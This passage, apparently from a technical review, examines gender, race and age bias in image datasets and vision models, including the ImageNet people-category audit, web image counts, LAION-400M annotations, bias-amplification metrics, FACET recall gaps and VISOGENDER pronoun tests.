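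Yang and colleagues then tested whether a classifier does better on words that people find easy to picture. They chose 143 safe categories that each had at least 1,000 pictures, and none was a subcategory of another. They drew 700 pictures from each category for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing, and trained a standard network, ResNet34, from scratch.

The network chose the right category for 55.9% of the test pictures. Its accuracy was 63.8% on the imageable categories and 53.0% on the rest. The correlation between a category's imageability score and the network's accuracy was 0.23, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

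Squaring that number gives about 0.05, so differences in imageability account for roughly 5% of the variation in accuracy between categories. The relation is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0048), but it is too weak to predict much about any one category. A developer who kept only the imageable words could expect better accuracy on average and would still have little idea whether the model could recognise, say, a bridegroom. Four of the researchers' examples show how loose the relation is:

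| Category | Imageability | Accuracy | Explanation by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% | The pictures look alike and differ from other categories |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% | The network confuses it with a second "bridegroom" category |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% | The pictures show all sorts of people talking |
| Ancient (a person of ancient times) | 2.5 | 89% | Many pictures show artefacts instead of people |

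The low figure for bridegrooms is a poor measure of whether the network can recognise one. WordNet has one synset for a man who has recently married and another for a man taking part in his own wedding, and a photograph of a groom at the altar could reasonably belong to either. A network that recognised every groom but had to guess between the two synsets would be right about half the time. Yang and colleagues also describe the pictures as culturally biased, and other researchers have examined such bias using wedding photographs from different countries.

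The 53.0% accuracy on words that people find hard to picture is perhaps the more worrying result. Random guessing among 143 categories would be right 0.7% of the time, so the pictures had consistent features that the network could use. Those features may have been real signs of the role, or the costumes or objects that search engines tend to return for the word. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and would contain the same stereotypes. High accuracy here means that a model has learned how ImageNet depicts a role, which may not help it label people who actually hold that role.

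### Who appears in the remaining pictures

Of the 158 categories, 139 had at least 100 pictures. The researchers took 100 at random from each of these 139 and had Mechanical Turk workers mark the perceived gender, skin colour and age group of the people shown. For gender, the workers could choose male, female or unsure. A mark counted only if at least two workers, and at least half of those who saw the picture, agreed on it. In all, 109,545 judgments produced 43,897 marks.

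Women were under-represented overall, though some categories contained mostly women. On average, workers marked dark skin in only 6.2% of a category's pictures. The categories with far higher shares were "rapper" (66.4%), "first lady" (51.9%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). The figure for "first lady" is high because Michelle Obama was first lady when the team was building ImageNet. Workers were seldom unsure about gender, except in pictures of scuba divers in full gear (16.5%) and of newborn babies in the category "birth" (58.2%).

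These counts also depend on the workers' judgment of who belonged to the category, because they had to pick out the people who looked like members before marking anything. In a photograph of a male nurse beside a female doctor, a worker might pick the doctor as the "nurse", and the count would overstate the share of women in the category.

Yang and colleagues decided not to publish the demographic annotations for individual pictures, because recording the wrong gender or skin colour could distress the person shown. They instead proposed a tool for rebalancing the categories.

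### The objection to sorting people by picture

The researchers announced their findings on September 17, 2019. Two days later, the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019), an essay arguing that removing bad categories would not solve the problem. Crawford and Paglen had found that ImageNet labelled a child in sunglasses "failure, loser", a pregnant woman asleep on a plane "snob", and a young woman on a beach towel "kleptomaniac".

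Crawford and Paglen argue that these labels follow from assumptions the whole project requires: that a concept like "loser" is fixed and universal, that its members share some essence, and that this essence is visible in photographs. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They also mention that ImageNet had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, although a promotion does not change how a person looks.

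To show the public what such labels do, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen trained a model on ImageNet's people categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Users uploaded a photograph, and the model labelled each face it found. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the project a provocation. It did not measure how ordinary image models behave, since most of those were trained on the ImageNet competition's 1,000 categories, which did not include the insulting labels for people.

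The argument is convincing for "kleptomaniac" and "debtor", but less obviously so for "trumpeter", because a photograph can show a person playing the trumpet. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) address such cases by distinguishing what someone is doing from who they are. They ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labeled a "washerwoman", or a person at a piano a "rockstar". The label "trumpeter" similarly suggests a lasting identity, which a picture of someone playing the trumpet doesn't establish.

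Yang and colleagues had partly conceded the point. They asked whether it would be better to replace "basketball player" with an annotation for a person interacting with a basketball. They also warned that a label counted as "safe" because the word itself is inoffensive may still not be "possible, useful, or ethical" to infer from a picture. The remaining disagreement is about exceptions. Yang and colleagues would decide case by case, and suggest that identifying swimmers for safety monitoring might be justified. Luccioni and Crawford call any labelling of human identity from images without consent inherently problematic. A lifeguard system could meet much of their objection by detecting people in the water without labelling anyone "a swimmer". The same approach would replace "nurse" with "person in scrubs", which is safer but less useful to someone searching for pictures of nurses.

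Luccioni and Crawford also examined the 158 categories that remained. They found "friend" and "stranger", which depend on someone outside the picture, and two different categories each for "captain" and "runner". "Professor" also remained, although the instructions to raters had used it as an example of a word in the middle of the scale. "Legal representative" contained only men in business suits. They describe "rapper" as containing only Black men. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier count of 66.4% for dark skin, although some of the other rappers may have been marked as having medium skin.

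### What became of the categories

The ImageNet team stopped offering downloads of the full collection in January 2019, during the audit. In March 2021, the team announced that it had removed 2,702 people categories from the full collection and left the 1,000 competition categories unchanged (ImageNet, 2021). The figure of 2,702 appears to be slightly off, because it would leave 130 people categories. The copy of the new release on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has 2,674 fewer categories than the original, which leaves exactly 158.

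Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from the removed categories in the new release under other labels. Many of the label changes were harmless, such as "songstress" to "singer", but pictures once labeled "cover girl" were now labeled "G-string".

Few developers switched to the new release. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular library that had been trained on versions of the full collection. Only one used the filtered version, while 62 used the 2011 categories, in some cases through private copies at Google and Microsoft. The models' age alone doesn't explain this, since 20 of the 65 were newer than the filtered release. The researchers couldn't tell how many commercial systems had used the old categories. The filtered list has been more useful for testing than for training, and Gustafson and colleagues drew on it when choosing the classes for FACET.

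The original and filtered releases of the full ImageNet collection are both still available in 2026, as Hugging Face's *All the ImageNets* shows. Developers still train on the full collection, but some now use only the pictures. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image encoder trained without labels on the full collection and other sources, but does not specify which release. The encoder in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) was also trained without labels, on 13.15 million pictures from the full collection. Its developers probably used the filtered release, since it has about that many pictures and the original has 14.2 million.

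An encoder trained on ImageNet's images without its labels cannot learn the word "nurse" or any of the slurs. It still learns from photographs that search engines returned for "nurse" and that workers judged to show a nurse. Filtering WordNet's list has no effect on CLIP-type models, whose users can still enter any of the 2,674 removed labels and get a score for it.

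## Who appears in pictures of each occupation

CLIP-type models learn about nurses from the pictures published next to the word "nurse", so it matters who is in those pictures. Researchers first counted the people in image search results and later in training data. They have compared these counts with labour statistics and with the output of trained models.

### Early counts of search results

For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Three Mechanical Turk workers marked the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers then dropped the occupations they could not count reliably, which left 45. Hairdressers were dropped because too many of the pictures also showed a client. The researchers decided against asking the workers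 which person was the hairdresser, because the workers might rely on their own ideas of who cuts hair.

For the 45 occupations, the pictures followed the labour-force baseline fairly closely but showed somewhat too few women. If women made up half of an occupation's workforce, they would make up about 45% of the people in its pictures. There was also some evidence that the pictures exaggerated each occupation's existing imbalance, although it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). In male-dominated occupations both distortions lowered the share of women, while in female-dominated ones they roughly cancelled each other out.

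A count of women can also include pictures that barely show the occupation. Kay and colleagues describe a "sexy construction worker problem", in which the pictures of female construction workers they studied tended to be sexualised caricatures. These pictures raise the share of women in the count, but a model trained on them would learn little about women who work on building sites.

In *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, Celis and Keswani (2019) repeated the search for the same 96 occupations in December 2019. The share of women had risen from 37% to 45%. People of the minority gender in their occupation, such as male nurses, still made up only 30% of those pictured, up from just over 20%. Workers who rated skin tone marked 52% of the pictures as showing fair skin and 10% as showing dark skin, and the rest had no usable label. For 35 of the 96 occupations, the top 100 results included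 no dark-skinned person of the minority gender.

### Google's pictures for 3,495 roles

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) made a much larger count. They took 3,495 social categories from WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's categories. These included occupations such as "physicist" and looser roles such as "neighbour" and "colleague". In August 2020 they searched Google Images for each category and saved the top 100 results, a total of 349,500 pictures. They ran the searches on servers in New York from new accounts so that Google couldn't adapt the results to a user's history. Searches from five cities in other countries, including Bangalore and Singapore, gave similar results.

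Software cropped each picture closely around each face, and 6,392 Mechanical Turk workers labelled the faces, with three workers per face. The crop removed most of the scene, so workers had little chance to guess a person's gender from the job. However, the method counts every face in a picture, so a hairdresser's client counts towards "hairdresser".

Each category received a score from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), with 0 for equal numbers. For the 685 occupations that the researchers could match to 2019 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the mean score was 0.15 in the pictures and 0.08 in the workforce. A score of *s* means that the share of men is (1 + *s*)/2, so on average men made up 57.5% of the people pictured in an occupation and 54% of its workers.

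That gap of 3.5 percentage points is modest, and close to the five points that Kay and colleagues estimated for a balanced occupation. It shows that women are under-represented overall, but it is a poor measure of whether the pictures exaggerate stereotypes, because if every pictured nurse were a woman and every engineer a man, the two scores would average zero.

Guilbeault and colleagues compared the pictures with text from Google News. They used word vectors, which were derived from which words appear near each other in about 100 billion words of news, to measure whether each category was closer to words such as "he" and "man" or to words such as "she" and "woman". The gender scores from pictures and text were moderately correlated (0.5), but the scores from pictures were more extreme for both male-leaning and female-leaning categories. One likely reason is that a sentence about a doctor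 can leave out the doctor's gender, while a photograph of a doctor's face usually suggests one.

The comparison with text is less reliable than the comparison with the workforce, because a share of faces and a distance between word vectors have no common unit. The raw text scores ranged only from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy", and the researchers rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. Other ways of rescaling gave the same result, but any claim that pictures are "more extreme" than text still depends on some conversion between the two measures.

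### What searching does to beliefs

The same researchers tested whether searching for pictures changes people's beliefs. In March 2022, 423 people from a nationally representative American sample completed the main version of the task. Each participant received 22 occupations, drawn at random from a list of 54. One group found and uploaded a picture of each occupation from Google Images, and another uploaded a description from Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, again from −1 to 1.

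The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. The text and control groups did not differ measurably. The average difference of 0.06 is small, but the difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the text group rated "model" at −0.32 and the picture group rated it at −0.62.

It is unclear how long the effect on these ratings lasts, because participants gave them immediately after each upload and the follow-up used a different test. Three days later, participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone pairs men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only the picture group still showed a stronger bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results "suggestive", and the picture and text groups had not differed significantly when they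 took the test right after the task.

In an earlier experiment by Kay and colleagues, participants estimated the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they saw search results whose gender mix the researchers had altered, and estimated again. On average, the altered results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, and participants' original opinions had far more influence. Those opinions were already fairly accurate, which may be why a single page of pictures changed them so little.

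In a separate task, participants chose one picture to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation. They tended to choose people of the occupation's majority gender, even after the researchers controlled for how professional or competent the people pictured looked. People who publish pictures may make similar choices, which would make later search results more imbalanced.

### Younger women and older men

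Even when pictures show similar numbers of women and men, the two groups can differ in other ways, such as age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos from Google, Wikipedia and other sites. Some of the evidence uses celebrities whose ages are public, so it doesn't rely on guessing age from appearance. Among these celebrities, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men in pictures from the film database IMDb and 3.3 years younger in pictures from Wikipedia.

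American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The researchers could compare the pictures with the workforce only by industry, because no statistics gave both age and gender for individual occupations. The tendency to show men as older than women was stronger for occupations with higher status and pay, but the correlations were only about 0.1, so status and pay each explained roughly 1% of the variation.

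The researchers also ran a search experiment with 459 people. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in the occupation as 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and those who uploaded one of a man estimated it as 0.64 years higher. Because participants chose their own pictures, those who already thought of an occupation as young may have been more likely to pick a woman, so the picture may not have caused the whole difference.

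If training data have the same pattern, a model could learn to link senior roles with older men in particular. An audit that compared women with men but ignored age would partly miss this, and might underestimate the problem for young female surgeons.

### Labelling 200 million people

Search results are a stand-in for the pictures that models learn from. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined actual training data in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web pictures with their alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. Developers have used it to train open versions of CLIP. Some pictures had gone offline, so the researchers worked with 375.7 million.

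Nobody could label so many pictures by hand, so the researchers used a chain of models. A detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which were too small for reliable automatic gender labels, leaving 199.9 million. Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, except for some of the rare "mixed" boxes, where they accepted agreement between two. They used most of these to train a smaller classifier based on SigLIP, which labelled the whole collection.

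About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. A similar procedure for perceived race and ethnicity classed more than half of the boxes as unclear. About 28% showed people labelled White, roughly four times as many as showed people labelled Black, the next largest group.

Some groups also appeared more often than expected, based on their overall share, in pictures whose alt-text contained words related to crime. Men appeared 57% more often, people labelled Black 51% more often, and people labelled Middle Eastern about three times as often. A model trained to match these pictures with their texts could learn to associate these groups with words like "criminal".

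### What the 60 to 70 per cent means

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether models copy the gender imbalance in the data. For each role, such as "sailor" or "client", they took the pictures that had the word in their alt-text and showed only women or only men. They measured the imbalance for that word by the share of these pictures that showed women.

They measured CLIP's lean by comparing the word's text vector with the vectors of a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men:

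$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{women}} - \bar{s}_{\text{men}}}{\sigma}$$

The two terms in the numerator are the word's average cosine similarity to the pictures of women and to those of men, so a positive value means the word matches the pictures of women better on average. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of all the similarities, puts different words on a common scale. The researchers also generated 100 pictures for each word with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text, and calculated the share showing women.

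The main analysis used 2,261 words from Guilbeault and colleagues' list, each appearing at least 100 times in the alt-texts. The researchers fitted a straight line to predict the model's lean from the data's lean and calculated R², the proportion of the variation between words that the line accounts for. For CLIP, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures of women and men they used. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The statement that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias is based on these results.

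The percentage therefore describes how much of the variation between words the data explain. It does not mean that a model is 60–70% as biased as its data, or that correcting the data would remove that much bias. For example, if the data show 20%, 50% and 80% women for three words and a generator produces 0%, 50% and 100%, the three points lie exactly on a line and R² is 1, even though the generator exaggerates both imbalances.

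A good fit also does not prove that the pictures caused the bias. For CLIP, the most plausible explanation is that the models copied the bias from their training data, since the ones Girrbach and colleagues tested were trained on LAION-400M itself. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is less direct because its training data came from a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar. Measuring how much different data would reduce the bias requires training models on that data, which other researchers have tried with rebalanced pictures.

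The figure also depends on the choice of words. The list includes words such as "aunt" and "uncle", which are gendered by definition. A model that learns their meanings will match its data on them, so the fit for occupations alone may be weaker. R² was lower for another list, which contained more general words, including adjectives.

Several things could account for the remaining 30–40%:

- Some of it is probably measurement error. If a generator's true share of women for a word is 50%, a sample of 100 pictures will often give anything from 40% to 60%. Errors in the gender labels add to this.
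- The relation may be curved. Allowing for curves raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so this explains little.
- A word may pick up a gender lean indirectly, from other words that often appear with it. Counting only the pictures captioned with the word itself would miss this.
- The training process may change the lean, for example by exaggerating it.

Girrbach and colleagues did not measure how much each of these contributes. Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people not labelled White.

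### Whether models exaggerate their data

Bias amplification is a stronger link between group and label in a model's output than in its training data. Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, reported it in models that predict several connected labels for a picture at once, including the person's gender. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, adapted their approach to Stable Diffusion. If women are *T* per cent of the people in the training pictures for an occupation and *G* per cent in the output, amplification is

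$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

For example, if women are 25% of the engineers in the training data and 10% of those in the generated pictures, *A* is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. A negative value means that the generated pictures are closer to equal numbers of women and men than the training data is.

Seshadri and colleagues applied the formula to 62 occupations and found average amplification of 12.6 points. They traced much of it to the captions in the training data. Caption writers mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, against 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts, such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic", left gender out, so the researchers had been comparing the output for neutral prompts with training pictures that included many people captioned as "female mechanic".

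Amplification fell to 8.7 points when the comparison included only training captions without gender words, and to 4.4 points when those captions also had wording similar to the prompts. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification was only 0.7 points, but those captions often specified a gender. For the captions that didn't, it was 2.1 points. Stable Diffusion thus mostly reproduced the imbalance in comparable training pictures and amplified it slightly.

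This experiment tested an image generator, so it doesn't show how much a labelling model amplifies bias. But the same problem can arise with labels. If the training pictures of nurses are mostly posed portraits and the test pictures show busy wards, a difference in the gender mix of the labels may come from the change of scene.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021) object in *Directional Bias Amplification* that the 2017 measure ignores how common each group is in the data. Suppose women are 30% of everyone in a collection but 40% of its chefs, so they are over-represented among chefs. A model that raises their share of chefs to 45% strengthens the link between women and that job, but the formula above gives 5 − 10 = −5, which wrongly indicates a reduction in bias.

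Their other objection is that the measure mixes different kinds of amplification. A model may let a person's gender affect the occupation label, or let the occupation affect the gender it reports, and one combined score cannot distinguish them. Wang and Russakovsky therefore score each direction separately. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) gives the formula for the effect of group on label as

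$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t}\left[y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\right]$$

Here *A* is the set of groups and *T* is the set of labels. Δ is the share of group *a* that the model labels *t*, minus the share labeled *t* in the data. *y* is 1 if the group and the label occur together in the data more often than by chance, and 0 otherwise. Including *y* makes every strengthening of an existing link a positive number.

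In the earlier example of 1,000 people in scrubs, 90% of the women and 46% of the men are nurses. The rule that labels women nurses and men doctors changes these shares to 100% and 0%. Both changes strengthen the existing link between gender and occupation. The shares for doctors change by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the score is the average of 0.10 and 0.46, or 0.28. The rule that labels everyone a nurse scores −0.22, which counts as reducing bias even though it labels no doctors correctly, so an auditor would need to report recall beside this score.

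Researchers have continued to revise these measures. *DPA* (2024) points out that the 2017 measure fails on balanced datasets, so it can't reliably show whether balancing the data has worked. For models that write captions, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that scores on an earlier measure, LIC, can be inconsistent across text encoders. Amplification scores are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same measure and similar data.

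### Labels from people and from models

All these counts depend on a person or model deciding who is a woman, and annotators may rely on the same stereotypes that the researchers want to measure. In the study by Kay and colleagues, many pictures of firefighters were dark silhouettes in uniform, and some annotators often marked them as male. Only 64% of the firefighter pictures got a majority label, so the researchers dropped the occupation. Guilbeault and colleagues used pictures cropped to the face, which makes this error less likely, and all three annotators agreed on 91% of the pictures.

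Even when workers all agree on a face, they can report only the gender they perceive. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on more than 500,000 pictures of celebrities with self-identified genders and got similar results, so perception alone is unlikely to explain the imbalance. Their main count leaves out non-binary people, because the researchers excluded the 2% of judgments in which workers chose "non-binary" and collected new ones until each face had three labels of "male" or "female".

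Skin tone is harder to label. When Celis and Keswani used a scale of six skin types, a majority of workers agreed on a type for only about 40% of the pictures. Merging the six types into "fair" and "dark" raised this to about 62%. For race and ethnicity, two people who checked the LAION-400M labels agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier. A better classifier could not do much to resolve disagreement between people.

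Models used as annotators have further problems. The gender classifier of Girrbach and colleagues was 97.2% accurate on its own test pictures, but three other models had already agreed on most of those, so they were probably easier than usual. It was 90% accurate on FACET, and the researchers attribute the difference partly to errors in FACET's labels. In a check of 648 pictures, the classifier never confused women with men, but it sometimes gave a gender to people who were mostly hidden, apparently based on their clothes. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to label gender and kept only pictures for which it was at least 90% confident. CLIP's text encoder is also part of Stable Diffusion, so the annotator and the generator may share some associations.

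The effect of such errors depends on whether they follow stereotypes. Suppose women are 10% of the people pictured in an occupation. If a model mislabels 5% of people at random, the count will be 14% women, making the occupation look more balanced than it is. If it mislabels a fifth of the women as men because of their work clothes, the count will be only 8%. Guilbeault and colleagues found a larger shortage of women when a deep-learning classifier labelled their pictures than when people did. Checking a sample by hand within each occupation would help to show which kind of error is occurring. The 648 pictures from LAION-400M cannot show this, because the researchers selected them by gender and race, without regard to occupation.

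## Accuracy tests on annotated photographs

Measuring a recall gap requires photographs labeled with each person's occupation and perceived gender. Pictures from the web rarely come with reliable labels for either, so Gustafson and colleagues hired trained annotators to add them. The resulting dataset, FACET, contains 31,702 photographs and 49,551 annotated people in 52 classes. Its terms of use forbid developers to train on the annotations.

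### How the designers built FACET

Gustafson and colleagues started with the 1,239 safe people categories from the ImageNet audit and kept those with at least 500 pictures, so that they could test models trained on ImageNet without modifying them. They left out narrow categories such as "surgeon", which is a kind of doctor, and focused on jobs, sports, arts and leisure. They did not choose categories by imageability, partly because some highly imageable ones, such as "black woman", describe a demographic group.

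The final list includes nurse (1,124 people), doctor (861) and teacher (216). It has waiters and bartenders but no chefs. The largest class is "lawman", with 4,609 people.

To find candidate pictures, the designers searched the captions and tags of roughly six million photographs for words related to each class, such as "flute" for flutists. They avoided using an image classifier because this would have skewed the selection towards people the classifier could already recognise. Annotators from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan (the paper's appendix adds Spain) then discarded about 80% of the candidates. They drew a box around each person who fitted a class and chose a main label. They sometimes added a second label, such as for a person in scrubs whose role was unclear, and a classifier that gives either label counts as correct.

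Nobody asked the people in the photographs their occupations, so the label "nurse" generally means that the caption suggested a nurse and an annotator thought the person looked like one. If annotators assumed that women in scrubs are nurses, the labels would reflect that stereotype, and a model with the same bias would score well. To guard against this, the annotators' training materials showed at least one masculine-looking and one feminine-looking example of each class. The counts are also reassuring. Among people whose gender the annotators marked, men make up 38% of the nurses and women 46% of the doctors, which is far from what a simple gender rule would produce.

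Perceived gender has the same weakness here as in the counts of training pictures. FHIBE, a newer collection of photographs of consenting people, avoids it by letting them describe themselves. FACET's annotators marked 67% of the people as having more stereotypically male attributes and 21% as having more stereotypically female ones, and could not tell for 11%. Only 95 people received the non-binary label, too few to calculate a gap for any occupation.

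### CLIP's recall gaps

For a class *c*, such as nurses, the recall gap is

$$\text{gap}_c = \text{recall}_c(\text{group 1}) - \text{recall}_c(\text{group 2})$$

Zero means no gap. One sentence in the FACET paper mistakenly treats 1 as the neutral point, but 1 is the largest possible difference between two shares. Gustafson and colleagues calculate the gap separately for each class because a model that favours women among nurses and men among gardeners could appear unbiased on average.

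They tested a 2021 version of CLIP on the roughly 21,000 pictures that show only one person. They reported results for a class only if it had at least 50 people in each group. The table gives some of these results. Its last column is a rough 95% margin of error, calculated here from the number of people annotated in each class, assuming CLIP recognises about half of them.

| Class | Gap in percentage points | Higher recall for | Women / men annotated | Margin of error |
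|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 16.0 | women | 145 / 302 | ±10 |
| Nurse | 12.9 | women | 535 / 322 | ±7 |
| Hairdresser | 5.2 | women | 85 / 342 | ±12 |
| Gardener | 16.4 | men | 173 / 266 | ±10 |
| Waiter | 8.3 | men | 109 / 204 | ±12 |

The gaps for waiters and hairdressers could easily be due to chance. The true margins of error are probably wider, because the test left out everyone who shared a picture with another annotated person. If the single-person pictures include about two-fifths of each class, the margins grow by half, and the gaps for reporters and gardeners are only slightly larger than the margins. A class that barely meets the minimum of 50 people per group could have a margin of almost 20 points. Teachers may not have met that minimum, since FACET has only 76 women teachers, including those in group pictures.

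Among dozens of classes, some will show a sizeable gap by chance, and those are the most likely to appear in a list of the largest gaps. FACET includes more men than women, which makes its figures for women less certain in most classes. The imbalance does not bias the gaps in either direction, because recall is calculated separately for each group.

CLIP's recall for retailers was 17.0 points higher for women than for men. The rate at which it mislabelled people from other classes as retailers was also 3.8 points higher for women, so part of the recall gap came from applying the label to women more often.

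Age gaps are measured on even fewer people, and FACET contains only 24 nurses who looked over 65. Gustafson and colleagues asked OFA, a model that draws a box around whatever part of a picture a text describes, to find the nurse. In their text, they report a gap of nearly 27 points between age groups, OFA's largest. But in their detailed results, averaged over stricter and looser standards for how well the box must fit, OFA found 34.5% of nurses who looked over 65, 31.8% of those who looked under 25 and 24.8% of those in between, a gap of just under 10 points.

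Image models may fail to detect some people, and so never label them. Gustafson and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN, a model that detects people but doesn't label their occupations. When the model's box around a person had to match the annotated box fairly closely, it located 85.0% of people with the lightest skin tone and 80.4% of those with the darkest. With a looser match, it located 98.4% and 96.5%, so most of the difference was in how precisely the model placed the box.

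### Later results with the same photographs

A larger CLIP-type model shows a much stronger pattern. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used 25,416 FACET pictures and 42 of the 52 classes, leaving out labels such as "patient" and "student". Overall, the model labelled 64.3% of the pictures correctly. Its labels for nurses and doctors were distributed as follows.

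| True class | Label given | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | nurse | 44.9% | 83.1% |
| Nurse | doctor | 20.1% | 3.1% |
| Doctor | nurse | 39.4% | 78.2% |
| Doctor | doctor | 37.2% | 13.4% |

The model labels most women as nurses, whether they are nurses or doctors. Nurses are about five percentage points more likely to get the label "nurse" than doctors of the same gender, while women are almost 40 points more likely to get it than men in the same profession. The model labels even male doctors "nurse" slightly more often than "doctor", so it also leans towards "nurse" in general.

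The recall gap for nurses is 38 points here and 12.9 points in the original test, so FACET doesn't give a single figure for CLIP's bias about nurses. The difference doesn't show that larger models are worse, because the two tests used different models, label lists and selections of pictures.

Large gaps can appear by chance in a long list of comparisons, so Yasser and colleagues also required at least 20 pictures per group and corrected for the number of tests. The distribution of labels still differed significantly by gender in 19 of the 42 classes, and by age in seven. The model recognised 80.4% of young nurses and 48.6% of older ones, though the second figure can be based on a few dozen people at most.

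Excluding small classes makes the averages steadier, but it can remove the most informative comparison. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) describes an evaluation that drops every FACET class with fewer than 1,000 samples, leaving 18 occupations. Doctors and teachers fall below that limit by FACET's counts. A test without doctors can't show whether a model mistakes women doctors for nurses, so a model could score better without having changed.

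*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses FACET, to test several models that answer in words, including InternVL3.5. The questions take the form "Is there a {gender} {occupation} in the photo?", and the main results use 500 balanced samples for each model and dataset. Each question tests gender and occupation together, so if a model wrongly answers "no" for a woman who is a doctor, the answer alone doesn't show whether it misread her gender or her job.

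### Pronouns for people at work

Hall and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from a visible occupation to gender. Their dataset, VISOGENDER, covers 23 occupations in 690 photographs, which they found through Google and the photo site Pexels in spring 2023. For each occupation, ten pictures show one person with a typical object, and the model chooses between a caption with "her" and one with "his". Another 20 show the professional with a second person, such as a patient, and include five pictures of each of the four gender combinations.

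The design separates two kinds of bias. Resolution bias is the gap in how often a model picks the right pronoun:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy for men} - \text{accuracy for women}$$

Researchers measure retrieval bias, or bias in search results, by giving the model a neutral text such as "the doctor and their patient", having it rank a gender-balanced set of pictures, and counting the men and women near the top.

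Most of the models did well on photographs of one person and badly on photographs of a man and a woman together. The table shows accuracy, with Δ in brackets.

| Model | One person | Two people, same gender | Two people, different genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% (−14) | 79% (−18) | 36% (−35) |
| BLIP-2 | 92% (−9) | 93% (+6) | 60% (+9) |
| GIT | 96% (−7) | 97% (−7) | 48% (−47) |

BLIP-2 and GIT are captioning models. When a photograph shows two people of the same gender, a model can choose the right pronoun without working out who the professional is, because the same pronoun applies to both. When it shows a man and a woman, CLIP was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

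CLIP's figures for mixed pairs imply that it chose the right pronoun for about 54% of the women professionals and 19% of the men. It therefore chose "her" more often when the woman was the patient or client (81%) than when she was the professional (54%). An auditor who looked only at Δ would report a large bias in favour of women. The more basic problem is that the model couldn't connect the pronoun to the right person, and often chose "her" when a woman was present.

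In the search test, the same model favoured men, returning on average about 5.8 pictures of male professionals and 4.2 of female ones in its top ten results. This bias was small, but it was more than three standard deviations from the average for random rankings. A model can therefore favour women on one of VISOGENDER's measures and men on the other.

Hall and colleagues also added "their", which is always grammatically correct, as a third choice. CLIP chose it for 17% of all pictures and BLIP-2 for 1%. For mixed pairs, CLIP's share rose to 31%, close to the one in three expected by chance, so this probably reflects random choice more than avoidance of gendered pronouns.

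The single-person pictures show five women and five men per occupation, so one wrong answer changes a group's accuracy for that occupation by 20 points. Results for individual occupations are therefore weak evidence, although the totals are more reliable. CLIP's 14-point gap on the single-person pictures has a sampling error of about seven points either way. Hall and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their own pictures and got nearly the same averages, which suggests that the result does not depend on a few unusual photographs. This check can't show what pictures another search would have found.

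The choice of occupations also skews the test. The researchers dropped jobs for which they could not find enough pictures of every combination of genders, citing a woman plumber with a male client as an example. This was most likely to exclude the most segregated jobs, where a model might make its worst mistakes. The food-service jobs are waiter, bartender and baker, so chefs are missing here too.

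*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) adapts VISOGENDER to prompts that contain worked examples, to see whether the examples shift a model's choice of gender. Some of the pictures must serve as examples, which leaves even fewer for the test.

### When women and men appear with different things

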